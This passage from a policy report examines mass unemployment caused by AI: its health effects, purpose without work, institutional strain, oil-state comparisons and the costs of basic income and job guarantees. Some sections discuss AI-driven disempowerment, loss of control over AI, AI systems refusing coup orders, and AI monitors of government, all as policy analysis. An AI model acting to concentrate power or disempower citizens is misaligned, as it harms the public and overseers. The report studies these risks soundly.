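which is 50 to 75 percent of the long-run effect. Less predictable earnings could account for roughly another fifth. If these links are causal, steady and full income replacement would prevent most of the long-run deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter don't go that far, because a man who becomes depressed after a layoff might both earn less and die sooner. The sharp rise in the first year is harder to explain, since pay, routine and workplace all changed at once.

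Most of these men found other jobs at lower pay, so the results reflect a severe career setback more than a life without work. Time spent out of work after the layoff had no clear separate effect on mortality. Overall death rates tend to fall during recessions, possibly because people have more free time and fewer accidents at work or on the road. Some of that benefit might last in a society with little paid work and secure incomes. In Marienthal, the doctor reported that adults' health had at first improved once they no longer breathed the dust of the mill.

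The evidence on mental health covers many more people. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined both 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. On average, unemployed people were 0.51 standard deviations more distressed than employed people. If distress follows a bell curve, the typical unemployed person is more distressed than about 70 percent of people with jobs. Among the unemployed, 34 percent had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of the employed. Distressed people are also somewhat more likely to lose their jobs, but Paul and Moser found this effect too weak to explain the gap.

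If the same gap of 18 percentage points applied to the 95 million extra unemployed Americans at the lower end of the planning case, about 17 million more people would have psychological problems.

It isn't clear how much of this distress money would prevent. Paul and Moser found more harm in countries with weak unemployment protection or very unequal incomes, which suggests that money matters. But *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (McKee-Ryan, Song and colleagues, 2005) pooled 104 studies and found that the amount of unemployment benefit made no difference. Both comparisons are indirect, because countries with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, and few benefits replace a whole wage for long. Programmes to help unemployed people reduced distress by about 0.35 standard deviations even among those who stayed unemployed, so some of the harm can be treated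 without finding people jobs.

### Paid work compared with the same amount of cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh that separated work from income more directly. Rohingya refugees there cannot legally take formal jobs, and restrictions on movement keep most from finding informal ones. The researchers randomly assigned 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 to receive paid survey work, a weekly cash payment of equal value, or neither.

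Work improved psychosocial well-being substantially more than cash did. In a 2021 version of the paper, the researchers reported that cash alone brought no improvement, although each weekly payment was more than twice recipients' initial savings. The benefits of work were concentrated among men. Sixty-six percent of the workers said they were willing to continue without pay.

These results count against the idea that people miss work only because they miss the money. They also come from a place where joblessness was already normal, so work still mattered to people even when many of their neighbours were jobless.

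But people in a camp have few other ways to fill a day. Someone in a rich country with a replaced salary could study, travel, coach a team or look after a grandchild. The cash was also a small, temporary payment to people in deep poverty, and cash has raised well-being in trials elsewhere. The survey job combined routine, company, a task and the status of having been chosen, and the experiment can't separate their effects. If most of the benefit came from routine and company, a choir or a college course might work as well as a job. If it came from feeling useful, people might need subsidised or shared work, or something else that others depend on.

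### When most other people have no job either

If much of the shame of unemployment comes from being an exception, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. Clark tested this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), using seven years of British survey data. Unemployed people had better well-being when more people in their region or household were also unemployed. The effect was much stronger for men. In an earlier version (2001), Clark reported that other people's unemployment often made those with jobs feel worse.

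The gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people can be smaller in places where both groups are worse off. Suppose that in a prosperous region, employed people rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and unemployed people rate theirs at 5. In a depressed region, the ratings might be 6.5 and 4.5. The gap is 2 points instead of 3, but both ratings are lower. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany*, Clark, Knabe and Rätzel found a similar pattern among men. High regional unemployment lowered the well-being of both groups, but it hurt unemployed men less. They found no such difference among women. McKee-Ryan and colleagues found that the unemployment rate made no difference to how much harm unemployment did.

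None of the British or German regions came anywhere near 60 percent unemployment, so the size of the effect at that level is a guess. The Marienthal researchers suspected that families might give way to despair at higher incomes than in Marienthal if some of their neighbours still had work. Some wives at first believed their own husband was the only man who couldn't find a job, and kept sending him out to look.

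In the planning case, between 12 and 25 percent of adults would still be employed, and everyone else would know some of them. Joblessness would be ordinary, but a job could become a mark of distinction because so few people had one. The stigma of being out of work would be more likely to fade if people thought jobs went to the lucky, or to those who wanted them, rather than to the deserving.

Retired people are the largest group who already live without jobs, and many of them live well. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement became substantially more satisfied with life, on average. They had no job before or after, but other people no longer expected them to work. This is strong evidence that part of the harm of joblessness comes from failing to meet an expectation, which a society could change. In Pennsylvania,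 Sullivan and von Wachter also found almost no long-run effect on mortality among men laid off after the age of 60, who could soon draw pensions and use public health insurance.

Retirement may be a poor model for joblessness at 35, though. Retired people usually have decades of work behind them, and they and their neighbours tend to think they have earned the rest. They also expected to retire, and their friends retire at about the same time. A government could give younger people a pension, but they would still lack that history.

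### Losing a job and never having one

Most of this evidence concerns people who once had a job. A laid-off accountant loses colleagues, a routine and a career she may have spent ten years building. Someone who leaves school and never finds work has none of these to lose, so we can't infer from the Pennsylvania figures how joblessness would affect that person's health.

The harm of losing a job seems to last. *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration* (Clark, 2006) found little sign in three large European surveys from the 1990s that people got used to being unemployed. But those people lived in societies that expected them to work. The results might be different for a generation whose parents and teachers never told them to prepare for a career.

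In *Work Quake*, a collection of essays by Hutson, Downes and colleagues, Stephen Downes argues that worries about self-worth are mistaken because people will adapt to AI systems, and those who grow up with them will find new ways to be effective. This is an opinion, and the little evidence on young people without work is less encouraging.

In Marienthal, the researchers held an essay competition for young people on how they saw their future. Only 15 entered, although the prize was a new pair of trousers. The five apprentices among them described definite plans, such as qualifying as a tailor, becoming a cutter and opening a shop. The others wrote about general hopes, such as the coming of socialism, but not about their own lives. The team struggled to meet most of the village's teenagers, who stayed away from the sports doctor and the gymnastics course and just "hung around". Fifteen essays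 are very weak evidence, and the more ambitious teenagers may have been the ones who found apprenticeships. Still, it's plausible that a career gives young people a series of steps to plan around, and that money alone would not.

The Rohingya experiment measured what people gained from starting work, rather than what they lost when a job ended. Many participants had presumably worked before they fled Myanmar, so they were not new to employment, but their response suggests that going without work can be harmful long after the shock of losing a job.

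People who lose a job and young people who never find one would need different help. The risk of dying is greatest in the first few years after losing a job, so people who lose one need income and medical care immediately, and perhaps counselling. Young people who never find one need some other recognised way to become adults, with skills to learn and people who rely on them. The first group would be larger if unemployment rose quickly, and the second if it rose slowly.

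### Purpose when nobody needs the work

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that the transition has gone well and asks what people would do with their lives. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to do other things themselves. Bostrom thinks this problem could largely be solved by a culture of leisure, in which schools would teach children to enjoy conversation, art, sport and nature instead of training them for work.

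Under *deep redundancy*, machines would also remove the practical reason for most unpaid effort. People would not need to exercise if a drug kept them equally fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge directly into their brains. A robot might even look after a child better than the parents could. The planning case is much closer to shallow redundancy, since some people still have jobs and family members still need one another.

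Bostrom's answer to deep redundancy is that people could still have great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also create purposes by choosing goals that rule out shortcuts. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot can't use a helicopter, so the effort is necessary even though nobody needed the climber to go. Other people can supply purposes too. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't do it for you. Bostrom accepts that some kinds of purpose might be lost, but thinks the gains could outweigh this.

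In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a life is meaningful when a person actively engages with things that they love and that are worth loving. Someone who happily spends their whole life on sudoku has a purpose, but on Wolf's view it doesn't give their life much meaning, because the puzzles have too little value apart from the pleasure of solving them. If Wolf is right, people can't create meaning just by choosing difficult goals. Searching for a cure for a disease matters because patients need one, and that reason would disappear if a machine had already found it.

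Bostrom can reply that friendship, beauty and family traditions are worth loving whether or not anyone needs them to survive. That seems right, and most people already find much of their meaning in such things. But many also want to be needed, and friends and relatives can't always satisfy that wish. A widower without children, for example, might have relied almost entirely on his job to feel needed.

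The Rohingya findings fit both views. Bostrom could point out that most of the workers valued the activity enough to do it unpaid. Wolf could answer that they were doing a real survey for people who wanted the results. An experiment that paid one group for useful work and another for equally sociable work that they knew was pointless would help show whether the activity or its usefulness mattered more.

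## How rapid change could strain institutions and concentrate power

In the planning case, at least three-quarters of adults would have no job, so they could outvote everyone else. Their votes would protect them only if governments could act in time and the people in power still had to answer to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technical progress in less than a decade. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. On that timeline, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part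 in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

People wouldn't think or learn ten times faster just because technology advanced ten times faster. If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining a century of technological progress that takes the usual hundred years, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

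Their estimate rests on a standard model of how research produces new technology:

growth rate of technology = *a* × *S*<sup>0.75</sup> / *A*<sup>2.4</sup>

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and dividing by *A*<sup>2.4</sup> accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, which in this model gives technical progress of 1.25 percent a year (0.75 × 4 / 2.4). Progress ten times as fast would need an immediate 21.5-fold jump in research effort, followed by growth of 40 percent a year, for a total rise of about 620-fold over a decade (21.5 × 1.4<sup>10</sup>). In the cautious scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it has caught up with human effort, or about ten-million-fold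 in a decade.

That leaves a lot of room for error, some of which is needed because experiments take time to run and laboratories take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for this. They also concede that if extra researchers soon ran out of useful work to do in parallel, the case for a tenfold speed-up would no longer be clear. Nobody has seen research effort grow anywhere near this fast, so the model predicts the direction of change more reliably than its speed.

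Institutions could fall behind even if change were much slower, because many of them work to fixed timetables. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' notice of such meetings. Suppose unemployment rose steadily from 4 to 60 percent in three years. If Congress took 18 months to pass and set up a new benefit, unemployment would be 32 percent when the first payments went out. If a House election took place at the start of the rise, unemployment would reach 41 percent by the next one, two years later.

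Some parts of a government may also keep up better than others. In the July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a researcher affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard points out that Congress and the courts have been much slower to adapt to AI than the executive. If agencies can draft and carry out decisions in hours while judges take months to review them, many will be hard to reverse by the time a court rules.

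### Which problems can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with the optimistic view that superintelligent advisers could solve these problems, but they expect a government to face many problems at once. Their list of "grand challenges" includes loss of control over AI, swarms of insect-sized drones, regimes that make their values permanent, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and damage to public reasoning. The list includes lost wages mainly as a cause of concentrated wealth. A cabinet responding to mass unemployment might therefore be dealing with several other emergencies at the same time.

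The table applies their tests for what can wait.

| Task | Can it wait for better AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new medicines by hand | Yes | Later AI would do it far faster |
| Most preparation for nanotechnology | Yes | It will probably arrive late in the transition |
| Preventing a seizure of power | No | People could take power with less capable AI, and would then control the superintelligence |
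| Agreeing to share power and gains | No | Whoever wins has little reason to sign afterwards |
| Setting norms for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting them now, and early rules can last for decades |
| Building institutions and training officials | No | It takes years, even with good advice |

Agreements to share power have to be made early, while no one knows who will come out ahead. The same is true of the income insurance scheme that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a one in ten chance of controlling ten people's lives. That is a reason to guarantee everyone some basic rights before the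 outcome is known.

Good advice also helps only if officials can get it and will listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff before an emergency. They can also agree in advance on what will count as the start of an emergency, since a series of modest advances may never seem urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

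### When a state no longer needs its people

Even a government that could keep up might have less reason to help. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, both argue that states treat their citizens well partly because they need them. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A state needs money, workers, and people to enforce its orders.
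2. Citizens supply all of these, so rulers gain from having educated, healthy and cooperative citizens.
3. AI and robots become able to do the work, generate the taxable profits and provide security.
4. Spending on citizens then brings rulers a smaller return, and countries or firms that spend the money on AI get ahead.
5. Citizens who object have less to withhold. A strike doesn't stop production, and a soldier who refuses an order doesn't stop the army.
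6. The people who control AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens everyone else further.

Drago and Laine name the "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than their wealth would suggest. In their example, parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but a state that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for schools.

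If machines replaced 70 percent of workers and output held up, as in the earlier example, the government would depend on capital for revenue about as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would fall from 71 to 27 percent, and the other 73 percent would come from capital. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia and 30 percent in Norway. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average developed country in 2022.

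Unlike oil fields, AI companies can move abroad and hire lobbyists. A government that got most of its revenue from a few of them might come to depend on those companies instead of its citizens. Drago and Laine expect competition between states to make this worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that didn't.

Even a dictator needs soldiers and police to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limits how much a government can harm the population they come from, since they may refuse to act or let someone else take over. An automated force would remove that limit. Bostrom and colleagues add that members of a regime with such a force could take a larger share of national output and control citizens' behaviour in finer detail. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues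 that democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had better armies and more productive economies. If he's right, military competition could favour less democratic countries once machines do the fighting.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence to AI without anyone planning it. Firms and ministries might each hand over tasks because AI does them better, until politicians rely on it to write laws and explain existing ones. People might lose nearly all their influence while staying well off, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford basic goods because machines outbid them for land and energy.

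They also argue that replacing lost income with state payments could add to the problem. A family that lives on wages can criticise a minister without risking its income, but if most families live on public payments, the government could pressure them by threatening to cut those payments.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that citizens could lose power to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But it argues that Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to think those people would lose power too, as long as AI systems do what they are told. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help workers who lose their jobs. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that elites who no longer depended on workers would have a motive to undo reforms such as public education, and no motive to support a basic income. He presents this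 as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

### Evidence from oil states

Drago and Laine's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals. In 2024, 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. The example is weak evidence, because minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue and Congo has a long history of war.

Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had its own autocrat, who ruled for decades. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept most of the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263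 to 109.

Two governments that didn't need their citizens' taxes treated those citizens very differently. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led some rulers, including Oman's, to buy support with welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work again. A ruler who gives in can change his mind later, and one with good surveillance and autonomous drones may have little to fear from a revolt.

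Norway is the best-known counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person, and its people are among the healthiest, best educated and richest in the world. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is probably the most useful finding in the literature on oil states for a government preparing for the transition, because it suggests that good institutions have to be in place before the money arrives.

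Norway is only a partial test, because most of its government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its companies and public services need Norwegian workers. Its history suggests that a democracy can handle a windfall, but it doesn't show that one would survive if most of its citizens had no economic role. No oil state has been in that position, because they all need people to guard the wells and staff the police.

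### Would voters act early enough?

Citizens of a democracy keep political power that doesn't depend on their work. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that an underclass couldn't be permanent in a country that stayed democratic. Few American politicians in either party strictly believe in free markets, and dislike of AI is one of the few things that unites voters in both parties. If AI caused widespread hardship, the government would have to respond.

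The example of retired Americans partly supports this reply. Most of them do no paid work, yet Social Security and Medicare take up a large part of the federal budget, and politicians are wary of cutting either. Retired people vote, a source of power that the intelligence curse argument tends to understate. They also have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and younger workers defend the programmes because they expect to use them. In the planning case, far more voters would depend on public support, with far fewer workers to back them.

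Job losses from Chinese imports give some idea of how voters react when work disappears. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that import competition cost the United States 2 to 2.4 million jobs over the twelve years from 1999 to 2011. That is about a fortieth of the 95 million extra unemployed people at the lower end of the planning case. Even so, Autor, Dorn and colleagues found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) that places more exposed to Chinese imports moved away from the political centre. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed areas with mostly minority populations became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. In Britain, Colantone and Stanig (2018) found that the regions hit hardest by Chinese imports showed more support for leaving the European Union.

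Voters reacted, but this did not bring quick help. Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost earnings, and the United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018, years after most of the jobs had gone. Angry voters may also choose politicians who blame each other's supporters, which makes it harder to pass a compensation scheme.

Mass unemployment from AI would be harder to ignore than the job losses of furniture and textile workers were, because it would affect almost every district and many well-connected professionals. Governments would therefore be more likely to respond early. But the official unemployment rate could understate the problem, and a rise from 4 to 10 percent would look much like an ordinary recession. By the time the difference was obvious, the owners of AI could be much richer and unions much weaker.

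### Unrest and repression

Large numbers of people with no income might riot, or they might give up. In Marienthal, most families became resigned after the mill closed. Carvalho argues that the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution instead raised the threat of socialist revolution, and that every advanced economy built a welfare state to avert it.

A ruler who cared only about staying in office would make concessions when

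cost of concessions < cost of repression + (chance of losing power × value of keeping it)

Suppose a ruler would lose 10 units of value by making concessions and 4 by using force, but force also carries a 20 percent chance of losing power, which the ruler values at 50. The expected loss from force is 4 + (0.20 × 50) = 14, so the ruler makes concessions. If automated police reduce the direct loss from force to 1 and the chance of losing power to 2 percent, the expected loss falls to 1 + (0.02 × 50) = 2, and the same ruler uses force.

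Economic growth has the opposite effect because it makes concessions less of a burden. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of its output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. If the burden of concessions in the example fell from 10 to 1, even this ruler would rather make them. The most dangerous period may therefore come when governments have cheap surveillance and drones but the economy hasn't yet grown much.

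An elected government has other motives, and its officials may refuse to take part in repression. AI could weaken that protection even without robot soldiers. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a hypothetical data centre full of automated tax inspectors that never leak, resign or complain when a government tells them to investigate its opponents.

### Protecting elections, courts and public information

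An election can remove a government only if the police and army accept the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI system should do if it is told to obey both the constitution and the president, and the two conflict. They think AI systems should refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones.

The Harvard and OpenAI researcher thinks this defence is bound to fail, because an AI system on a classified network has too little information about the outside world to determine whether an order is part of a coup, and because armed forces will insist on systems that follow orders predictably. He would rather give strong AI to the people who oversee the government. An AI monitor could read every classified file and then have its memory erased, so a legislature could give it access that no human inspector would get. But a government that controlled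 the monitor could switch it off, so the legislature or the courts would need to run it. Having AI systems refuse to help with coups still seems worthwhile as a backup, since it might stop one that the overseers missed.

Courts would also have far more work. If 95 million more people claimed benefits and officials wrongly rejected 1 percent of them, 950,000 people would have grounds for appeal. Judges would need more staff, their own AI tools, and the power to order payments while a case was pending. Kulveit and colleagues want laws and AI decisions to stay simple enough for people to understand and challenge.

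Voters need reliable information too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make propaganda cheaper and more persuasive, but also to help people check it. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. A fact-checking service would need a public record of its accuracy, and the government shouldn't be able to choose its answers. Kulveit and colleagues propose publishing new figures, such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes.

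Rules that limit AI may not last. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more money a restriction costs, the harder companies will try to get around it, and that countries that give up AI's benefits may lose influence to those that don't. They see such limits mostly as a way to gain time, and admit that nobody has a convincing plan to stop gradual disempowerment altogether.

The following safeguards would have to exist before most jobs go, because they become much harder to create afterwards.

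| Safeguard | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|
| Legal limits on automated police and soldiers, with independent inspection of their instructions | Human soldiers and police can block a power grab only while the state still needs them |
| Strong AI for legislatures, courts and the press | Purchasing and training take years, and the executive is already ahead |
| A legal right to income support that officials can't withdraw from critics | Once most households depend on payments, whoever controls the payments has power over them |
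| A binding agreement to share the gains, whether through taxes or public ownership of AI assets | The winners have less reason to agree once they know who they are |
| Several competing suppliers of advanced AI | A dominant company could use its wealth to resist being broken up |
| Independent figures on jobs, hours and income | Voters can't demand an early response to losses they can't see |

If there isn't time for everything, governments should limit automated force first, because voters could not easily undo the creation of an automated army that obeyed one person. Many other decisions can wait. As long as elections still work, voters can use the next one to correct a benefit that is too small or a tax that is too low.

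## Replacing lost incomes

Most rich countries already pay people who lose their wages, but nearly all of their schemes depend on most people having jobs. At 60 percent unemployment, benefits funded by workers' contributions would run out of money, and job-search rules would require people to look for jobs that don't exist. A regular payment to everyone would still work, but it would cost about an eighth of national income and replace only a small part of a typical salary.

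### Insurance against losing a job

Unemployment insurance works because many people pay in and few claim at the same time. If current workers paid for all the benefits, and earned about what the unemployed used to earn, they would have to contribute

contribution rate = share of old pay replaced × (unemployed people / employed people)

At 4 percent unemployment, replacing half of unemployed people's old pay would take a tax of about 2 percent on the wages of those still working (0.5 × 4/96). At 60 percent unemployment, the tax would have to be 75 percent (0.5 × 60/40), and at 80 percent unemployment it would have to be 200 percent, which is impossible.

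States' unemployment insurance reserves wouldn't last long. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026), 18 states had adequate reserves in January 2026, compared with 31 at the start of 2020. In its budget projections, the department expected the states to hold a combined $64.9 billion, net of loans, at the end of fiscal year 2026. Replacing half of the average wage for 95 million extra unemployed people would cost about $76 billion a week, so the reserves would run out in less than a week if everyone claimed at once.

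The actual bill would be smaller, because the American system misses most unemployed people. Since the pandemic programmes ended in 2021, about a quarter of unemployed people have received benefits, according to *Unemployment Insurance System Unprepared for Another Recession* by CBPP, a Washington think tank. Benefits replace less than 40 percent of wages on average, according to EPI, a labour research institute, and Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina pay for only 12 weeks (Fortune, 2026). Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that the application process is demanding, and a separate Equitable Growth piece notes that most entry-level workers don't qualify at all.

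NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from a workers' rights group, argues that Congress should repair unemployment insurance now, because it has only done so during crises. Better coverage would help a great deal if unemployment rose to 10 or 15 percent, but the system would not survive 60 percent unless its money came from something other than wages.

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when people who lose a job find a new one at lower pay. Until 2022, an American scheme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition paid some workers over 50 half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. But the product manager in Citrini's scenario, whose pay drops from $180,000 to $45,000, would need $67,500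 a year to make up half the gap. Someone who finds no job gets nothing, so wage insurance is most useful early in the transition, while displaced workers can still move into other occupations.

### Aid that depends on income

Means-tested aid goes only to people whose income or savings are below a limit. Supplemental Security Income, an American programme for poor people who are old or disabled, lets a single person keep no more than $2,000 in countable savings. Under a rule like that, a laid-off office worker would have to spend almost all their savings before getting help. If millions of households sold their shares at once to qualify, they would get low prices and give up capital just as it became the main source of income.

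Some aid also requires work. A 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they do 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, starting by January 2027. In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) point out that queues and loss of dignity discourage some of the people who most need help from applying, and that officials' mistakes exclude others.

A negative income tax removes some of these problems by running the payments through the tax system:

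payment = guarantee − (withdrawal rate × earnings)

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, a person with no earnings gets $12,000. Working always leaves people better off, because they lose only 50 cents of the payment for each dollar they earn. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, for a total of $17,000, and the payment stops at earnings of $24,000.

The tax office needs to know people's current earnings, but an annual return reports them too late. A woman dismissed in February would normally not report her lower income until the following spring. People also have a reason to hide earnings. In four negative income tax experiments that the US government ran between 1968 and 1980, participants systematically misreported their income and many dropped out (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*).

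Targeting payments by income saves less money as unemployment rises. If everyone with a job earns too much to qualify and nobody else has any income, a negative income tax at today's employment rate costs 41 percent as much as paying every adult the full guarantee. It costs 75 percent as much at 60 percent unemployment, and 88 percent as much at 80 percent. A government might then decide that checking incomes isn't worth the trouble, especially if it can recover the payment from rich people through taxes.

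### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income needs no test of income, savings or work. The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, of whom 269.8 million were adults, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years*. At $1,000 a month, paying all of them would cost

341.8 million × $12,000 = $4.1 trillion a year

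GDP was $33.0 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), by Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The basic income would therefore cost 12.4 percent of GDP. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute put the cost lower in Semafor, at $3.7 trillion, but that is too low for the current population.

A government could instead replace part of what each displaced worker used to earn. Wages and salaries ran at an annual rate of $13.55 trillion in the third quarter, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of Employees* (2026). If unemployment rose from 4 to 60 percent, 58 percent of today's jobs would be lost, and if it rose to 80 percent, 79 percent would be. The table assumes that the lost jobs paid the average wage, about $83,000, and that GDP stays the same.

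| Annual payment | Total cost | Share of GDP | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 to every resident | $4.1 trillion | 12% | $12,000 |
| $12,000 to every adult | $3.2 trillion | 10% | $12,000 |
| Half of lost wages, 60% unemployment | $4.0 trillion | 12% | $41,000 |
| Half of lost wages, 80% unemployment | $5.4 trillion | 16% | $41,000 |
| 80% of lost wages, 60% unemployment | $6.3 trillion | 19% | $66,000 |
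| 80% of lost wages, 80% unemployment | $8.6 trillion | 26% | $66,000 |

At 60 percent unemployment, replacing half of lost wages would cost about the same as paying everyone a basic income, but the money would go to different people. If two parents with two children both lost jobs that paid the average wage, they would get $83,000 a year from wage replacement or $48,000 from a basic income. A 22-year-old who had never worked would get nothing from wage replacement but $12,000 a year from a basic income.

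These are gross costs. If a doctor receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax, the payment costs the government nothing overall. Governments could recover much of the money this way while most people have jobs, but in the planning case they would have to recover it mainly from owners of capital. The same basic income would also take a larger share of GDP in a slump, rising to 21 percent if GDP fell by 41 percent, as in the earlier example.

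Far larger payments would require much more economic growth. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior policy adviser, argued in 2025 that growth from AI could raise a basic income to $10,000 a month, according to Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*. Paying that to every American adult would cost $32.4 trillion a year, or 98 percent of current GDP.

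A fixed payment would also shrink relative to a fast-growing economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) recommends considering linking payments to total output, disposable income or the capital stock. If GDP grew by 15 percent a year, about the rate reached in Anthropic's extreme scenario, it would quadruple in ten years, and an unchanged $12,000 payment would fall from 12 to 3 percent of GDP. But a payment linked only to output would shrink in a slump, when people needed it most, so it would also need a minimum that rose with the cost of living.

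*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) modelled a smaller payment of $5,000 a year in a world where capital's share of American income rises to 60 percent by 2060. As long as taxes on people's income or spending funded it, the payment made the lowest-earning 76 percent of Americans considerably better off and reduced GDP by 2 to 3 percent by 2050. Workers in this model still earn a large part of national income, so the results are weak evidence of how a basic income would affect an economy with hardly any wages to tax.

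### A guaranteed job

Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who wants work and can't find it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) notes that supporters often value work for more than the pay. A full-time job at $15 an hour would pay $31,200 a year. Wages for 95 million people would total about $3 trillion a year, before any spending on managers, tools or buildings. That is less than the basic income would cost.

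Finding that much useful work is the harder problem. The Works Progress Administration, the best-known American job scheme of the Depression, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak. India's rural job guarantee gave work to about 75 million households in 2020–21, but only for an average of about 50 days each. Much of that work was manual labour on roads, ponds and irrigation, which needs few specialised skills.

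The most relevant trial was in Marienthal, the village whose factory closure Jahoda and colleagues studied. From 2020, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone there who had been out of work for at least a year. The economists Kasy and Lehner found that participants had more secure incomes, better-structured days and more social recognition, though not better physical health. But the trial was small, with several dozen participants, and the organisers could design jobs around each of them.

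A national job guarantee would need perhaps 5 million supervisors if each oversaw 20 people. Its organisers would also have to choose work that would still be worth doing after machines became better at most things. Care, company for older people and local sport might qualify, but not filling in forms that software could complete in a second, which participants would probably recognise as pointless.

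### What trials of regular payments found

Four schemes come closest to testing a basic income, although none replaced the wages of a whole population.

| Scheme | Recipients | Payment | Effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, US | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month for three years | Participation fell by 3.9 percentage points |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya | Every adult in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day for 12 years | No overall change after about two years |
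| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people, aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the second year |
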